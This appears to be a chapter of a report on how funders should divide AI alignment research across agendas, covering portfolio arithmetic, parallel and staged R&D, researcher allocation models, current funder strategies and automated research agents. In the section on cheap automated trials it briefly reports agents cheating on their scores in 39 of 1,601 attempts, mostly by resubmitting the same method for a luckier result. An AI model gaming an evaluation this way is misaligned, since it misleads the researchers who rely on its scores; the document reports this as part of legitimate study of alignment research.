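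The biomedical findings that hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later. It is too early to tell whether alignment research follows a similar pattern, because the oldest list in the cohort dates from January 2020.

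## How to divide research effort when most directions fade

Most promising directions fade, and experts have shown little skill at picking the exceptions, so it is natural for a funder to back several at once. This gives less protection if the directions would fail for the same reasons.

### The arithmetic of a portfolio

If a funder backs ten independent alignment agendas, each with a 10 per cent chance of reaching its aim, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent.

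Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, for example that people can judge an advanced AI's work if another AI helps them. The assumption has even odds of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 20 per cent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45 per cent.

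| Portfolio | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Ten agendas, all on one assumption | 45% |
| Twenty agendas, all on one assumption | 49% |
| Ten agendas, five on each of two assumptions | 56% |
| Ten agendas, two on each of five assumptions | 63% |
| Ten agendas, each on its own assumption | 65% |

Moving five of the ten agendas to a second assumption helps more than doubling the number that share the first, so varying the assumptions matters more than adding projects. Even six fully independent agendas have a 47 per cent chance of at least one success, slightly higher than the chance for ten that share an assumption.

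Research agendas with different names can rest on the same assumption. Debate, iterated amplification and learning from human feedback all depend at some point on human judgement. Interpretability and chain of thought monitoring both depend on an AI's plans leaving a trace that overseers can read. A funder who already supports debate would probably gain more protection against a failed assumption by adding interpretability than by adding amplification.

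Uncertainty about the base rate also lowers the chance that at least one agenda succeeds. The 2026 retest of Transformer changes gives an estimated base rate of 12.5 per cent. If ten independent agendas each had exactly that chance, at least one would succeed 74 per cent of the time. Averaging over the range of plausible rates reduces this to 66 per cent, because a low true rate would hurt all ten agendas at once.

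When agendas share an assumption, the average number of successes doesn't change, and is still one for every portfolio of ten in the table. But it becomes more likely that several succeed or none do. That is bad for a funder who needs one working method, but it can help if safety requires two methods to work together. Two agendas with a 10 per cent chance each will both succeed 1 per cent of the time if they are independent, and 2 per cent of the time if they share the assumption.

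### How many to try, and in what order

In the 1950s the US Air Force had a policy of developing rival designs side by side. Nelson's RAND Corporation report *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) argued that this makes most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Suppose that each of several designs would cost about $100 million to finish, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and that $4 million of early work on a design would reveal its true cost. A single design would cost $104 million on average. Early work on three designs would cost $12 million, but the cheapest of the three would cost about $83 million to finish on average, for a total of $95 million. Early work on a fourth design would cost slightly more than it saved. If the early work cost $15 million per design, even a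 second design wouldn't be worth exploring.

The saving depends on learning something useful early. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends parallel work provided the first stages can substantially reduce uncertainty. Early work on an aircraft engine can do that, but early work on an alignment agenda may show that a method suits today's models and reveal little about whether it will suit more capable ones.

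In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. The second result holds only until success becomes too unlikely. Suppose that a success is worth 100 times the cost of one attempt, and that further successes add nothing.

| Chance that one approach succeeds | Independent approaches worth funding |
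|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 2% | 35 |
| 0.5% | 0 |

A low survival rate is a reason to fund more research directions, unless the odds are so poor that even one isn't worth its cost.

Scherer also found that a mixture of parallel and sequential work was more profitable than parallel work alone. A funder with ten possible attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, pays for all ten if it runs them at once. If it runs them one at a time and stops at the first success, it pays for 6.5 on average but may wait ten times as long. If it runs them in two rounds of five and skips the second round when the first succeeds, it pays for about eight on average and waits at most twice as long.

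Someone who tries options in sequence also has to choose the order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this for a searcher who faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known cost of opening, and who can keep only the best prize found. Each box has a reservation price z, which satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box and X is its prize. The searcher should open the box with the highest z first, and stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the z of every unopened box.

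The rule favours long shots more than one might expect. Suppose a safe project has a 50 per cent chance of producing something worth 100, a risky one has a 10 per cent chance of producing something worth 400, and each costs 20 to try. The safe project has the higher average value, 50 against 40. But its reservation price is 100 − 20/0.5 = 60, while the risky project's is 400 − 20/0.1 = 200, so the risky one should come first. A searcher who starts with the risky project can skip the safe one if the risky one succeeds, but a searcher who starts with the safe project would still want to try the risky one whatever happened. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for an example of Weitzman's where the box to open second has a higher average value, a lower cost and less risk.

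Weitzman's proof assumes that the boxes are independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others, and that the searcher must open a box before using its contents. Related research agendas break the first assumption. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped the second and found that both the best order and the stopping rule can change. Her version may suit alignment better, because a developer could end up relying on a method that nobody has been able to test on the system that matters.

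### How researchers divide themselves

These models have a single decision maker, but scientists mostly choose their own topics. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community should divide itself between rival approaches, and whether self-interested scientists would come close to that division.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. With n researchers, method A succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) and method B with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), so each extra person adds less than the one before. The chance that at least one method succeeds is 78 per cent if all ten work on A, and 80 per cent if eight work on A and two on B. Researchers who cared only about joining the more promising method would all choose A. But if each successful method earned a prize, shared equally among its researchers, some would choose B. With everyone on A, each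 can expect 7.8 per cent of a prize, while the first person to move to B can expect 12 per cent. A second person would also gain by moving, but a third wouldn't. Competition for prizes therefore produces the better division, though the benefit in this example is small.

The result depends on researchers knowing each method's success curve and how many colleagues have chosen it. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a less orderly process, in which nobody plans the outcome and scientists respond to their own findings, to what they learn from others, and to grants, prizes and prestige. If grants mainly reward quick and visible results, the same ambition could lead nearly everyone to choose one method.

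*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) drops the assumption that scientists have full knowledge. Its simulated scientists explore a landscape whose hills represent important research. Followers go where others have been, and mavericks avoid those places. Mavericks made the followers more productive, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields. In 2015 Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson traced that conclusion to errors in the model and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy.

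In work published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman studied how long a scientific community keeps pursuing more than one method. In his simulations, scientists repeatedly choose whichever of two methods looks better, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. When everyone sees every result, the community agrees faster but is more likely to agree on the worse method, because everyone can abandon the better one after a single run of bad luck.

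For example, suppose an established method works 50 per cent of the time and a new one works 55 per cent of the time, and researchers drop the new method if it succeeds in fewer than half of their trials. If three teams run ten trials each and pool the results, they will wrongly drop it about 23 per cent of the time. If each team judges by its own ten trials, all three will drop it only 2 per cent of the time. But separate teams are also more likely to persist with a worse method. If the new method works only 45 per cent of the time, at least one separate team will persist with it in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent if the teams pool their results.

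*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that the advantage Zollman found for limited communication appears only for some settings of the model, mainly those in which the better method is hard to identify. A funder seldom knows whether a real field resembles those settings. The broader idea that a group should explore several options before it converges has more support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different ways to improve group decisions work by prolonging this exploration. However, *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether diversity is the decisive factor.

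### The case for concentration

The portfolio arithmetic assumes that splitting a budget leaves each agenda's chances unchanged, which is false if an agenda needs a minimum number of people. If each agenda needs at least ten researchers to make progress, a hundred researchers spread evenly over 20 agendas will achieve nothing, but they could fully staff ten agendas.

Returns on research effort can also keep increasing above the minimum. Researchers who work on the same problem share software, data and trained colleagues, so each new project takes less work. In July 2023 the grant platform Manifund gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a small interpretability project. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, both recipients produced tools that interpretability researchers now use widely. The tools would have been much less useful if few people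 had worked on interpretability.

Funding a weak idea for variety can also be worse than putting more effort into a good one. Suppose that a funder already supports an agenda with a 10 per cent chance of success, and that a second team would raise that to 15 per cent. Spending the same money on an independent agenda with a 2 per cent chance would raise the overall chance of at least one success to only 11.8 per cent.

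Senior researchers may be scarcer than money. Manifund expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to reach AI safety soon but sees too few good opportunities to spend it on. If few people can lead a new agenda well, funding a twentieth agenda will mostly mean paying inexperienced people to lead it.

Short timelines support both spreading research effort and concentrating it. If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, there is no time to try agendas one after another, which favours parallel work. But there is also little time to build new teams, which favours existing ones. Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, emphasises speed and scale. It expects to need still more people and computing power eventually, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

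### Concentration in AI research

In the wider field of AI, researchers have measured whether work is becoming narrower. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined a repository of 1.84 million research papers, identified those about AI, and sorted their contents into topics. One of their measures of diversity was

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum covers every pair. Two equally common topics at a distance of 0.2 give a diversity of 0.05, while two at a distance of 0.8 give 0.20. A field therefore doesn't score highly just because it has many near-copies of one topic, much as a portfolio gains little from agendas that share an assumption.

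By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stagnated from 2017 until the data ended in August 2020, while the number of papers kept rising quickly. Only some alternative calculations showed a decline, so the evidence for narrowing is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

In samples of equal size, companies' research covered a narrower range of topics than other research. When Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and allowed for the number of papers, the difference in range was clearly larger than chance would explain in only 5 of their 18 calculations. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest institutions. Papers with company involvement received about twice as many citations as other papers, averaging 26.5 compared with 13.6.

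More recent studies suggest that the field has continued to concentrate on fewer topics. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five major conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year were about language models up to 2022, but 3,720 were in 2025, or 19 per cent of that year's total. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers have become more similar in topic as researchers gather around deep learning and generative AI, while the range of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) also suggests that deep learning has overshadowed other topics.

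A topic's share of papers can fall without researchers leaving it. The five conferences accepted eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, so a topic with the same number of papers in both years would have lost seven eighths of its share. Reinforcement learning papers grew nearly ninefold, but their share rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 per cent.

Concentration may also be a sensible response to success, since language models work well on many problems. Klinger and colleagues give an economic reason to suspect that concentration goes too far. A researcher who keeps an unpopular alternative alive bears the whole burden, but others get most of the benefit if the popular approach later fails. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* concludes that competition can lead companies to duplicate too much research, although some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the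 chance of success.

### How funders spread their grants

Funders of AI safety currently use very different strategies.

| Funding | Amount | How the funder spread it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, 2025 | About $40 million | 21 research directions in five clusters |
| The Alignment Project's first round, 2025–26 | Over £27 million | More than 60 projects, up to £1 million each |
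| Manifund's regranting programme, 2025 | $2 million | 13 people, who each chose projects |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, 2026 | $160 million | One organisation |

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, the topics in its 2025 call ranged from detecting attempted misuse of models to theoretical work on rare failures. The call averaged about $1.9 million per direction. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical safety team's total for 2025 at more than $150 million, so the grant to Resolution was about as large as the team's spending for the whole year.

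Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as a deliberate change. Most of the funder's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, though it doesn't think every organisation or idea should grow. This plan is reasonable if the funder's conviction predicts success, which nobody has yet shown.

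The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities, and invites applicants from many disciplines. According to the news site Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, it began with £15 million, less than a third of the £59 million that another British agency had committed to a single programme, Safeguarded AI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that it made its first awards that month to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant was at most about £450,000, enough to fund a few researchers for a year or two.

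The Alignment Project also funds work toward two different aims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes these as preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and designing systems that don't try. Methods for the first aim can work even if methods for the second fail, so splitting the money this way is safer than funding 60 versions of one idea.

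The number of grants is an imperfect guide to the variety of research. Resolution employs both theorists and experimentalists and could pursue several agendas at once, while 60 small projects might all depend on human judgement. To measure variety properly, funders would have to record the main assumptions behind each grant, and none of these funders seems to publish such a record.

### What cheap automated trials change

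AI agents can now carry out some alignment experiments by themselves, which makes it much easier to try an idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten measurable problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and shared the results. Each test trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

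The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a benchmark score from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap. They combined the scores from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

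Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea for one of seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The agents could revise their methods after seeing results, but the human researchers couldn't. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150. Among that many equally good methods, luck alone would make the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Luck can't explain everything, because the top methods also improved results on a hidden benchmark for all ten problems.

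An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200. At those prices, a funder with a measurable problem should test far more ideas and worry less about choosing between them in advance.

More trials don't always bring more variety. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used one family of techniques. Hundreds of trials this similar rest largely on a single assumption. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, scores on the target benchmarks were as good or better. In a separate behavioural test, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

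Two studies had different results on whether it helps to assign the agents different starting points. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Agents assigned different directions improved faster and finished with higher scores than agents without them, which soon settled on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting with human ideas, even when five agents each received a different one. The type of guidance may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues gave broad directions, having found in earlier trials that lists of specific ideas worked much worse. Chen and colleagues gave specific ideas to newer agents that had already read a survey of the literature.

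The agents' results are also relevant to Zollman's claim about communication. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents from reading one another's findings, the agents closed 17 per cent of the sycophancy gap, down from 23 per cent. Sharing seemed to help here, though there was only one run with sharing and one without.

It is less clear whether successes on small models carry over to large ones. Wen and colleagues' agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost by using weak labels, while the best method that two human researchers tuned over seven days recovered 23 per cent. But when the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise.

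Chen and colleagues had a more encouraging result with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 raised its score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, close to the released version's 72 per cent. The agents had used the same audit to choose their method, so the true gap may be wider.

Automated trials make the measurable part of alignment much cheaper but do little for problems without a reliable test. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations, and they hope people will spend the time they save on vaguer and riskier work. But funding could instead go to whatever agents can score. The scores also need protection from cheating, which Chen and colleagues caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier result.

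### Staged funding

A funder can make many small grants and then expand those that do well. Suppose that an agenda costs ten units, one for a first stage and nine for the rest, and has a 10 per cent chance of success if fully funded. After the first stage, 80 per cent of the agendas that would work pass a test, as do 20 per cent of those that wouldn't. On average, 26 per cent of agendas pass. If only those receive the remaining nine units, the average cost per agenda is 3.34 units instead of ten.

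| Use of 100 units | Agendas started | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fund every agenda in full | 10 | 65% |
| Fund in stages, with the test above | 30 | 92% |
| Fund in stages, with a test that passes 26% at random | 30 | 55% |

Staged funding is therefore very valuable when the test between stages is good, but worse than funding without stages when the test is useless. It also requires enough research agendas to fund at the start. If only ten independent agendas exist, staging with the good test lowers the chance of at least one success from 65 to 57 per cent, although it saves two thirds of the money. The first grant must also be large enough to produce a fair result, because otherwise the test will mostly measure how little money the team had.

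Funders already release money in stages, but often on conditions other than research success. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $108 million of the grant is base funding, while the other $52 million depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Those conditions can show whether a new organisation can use more money, but not whether its methods work.

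Manifund gives people small budgets to distribute and adds to the budgets of those who choose well. It considers its best early choice to be a $143,000 grant in 2023 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund estimates that if the grant had been a stake in Resolution's funding, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme has spent in total. But that estimate measures how well Timaeus attracted another funder. If Manifund's grant partly influenced that funder, the two judgements aren't independent evidence that the research is good.

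### Stopping rules

To decide when to stop pursuing an agenda, researchers need to estimate how quickly it would show progress if it worked. Suppose an agenda has a 10 per cent chance of working, and a working agenda would have a 30 per cent chance of reaching a certain milestone each year, while a failing one would never reach it. After three years without the milestone, the chance that the agenda works falls to 3.7 per cent. If even a working agenda had only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the milestone each year, the chance that it works would fall only to 7.5 per cent. Three years without the milestone is therefore much weaker evidence against a slow agenda, so a single deadline for every agenda would unfairly penalise slow work such as theory.

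A stopping rule needs a specific result and a date, both agreed before the work begins. Otherwise a team can always find some progress to report. Teams also sometimes continue despite bad news, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. The rule should be applied by someone whose salary and reputation don't depend on the agenda.

The rule must distinguish a bad idea from a bad attempt. Wen and colleagues point out that an automated search that uses only final scores may abandon a whole direction because one training run became unstable. An agent that reads the training records can find the fault, change a setting and try again. Human reviewers can make the same distinction if the grant pays for a proper account of what went wrong.

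Stopping a project is also less risky if someone can restart it later. Neural networks returned after years of neglect, and a funder who closed every unfashionable line of research might have lost them. Keeping a closed project's code, data and failed results where others can find them takes little effort. The automated agents record every failed approach by default, so the next team can check whether it still fails when models or hardware change.
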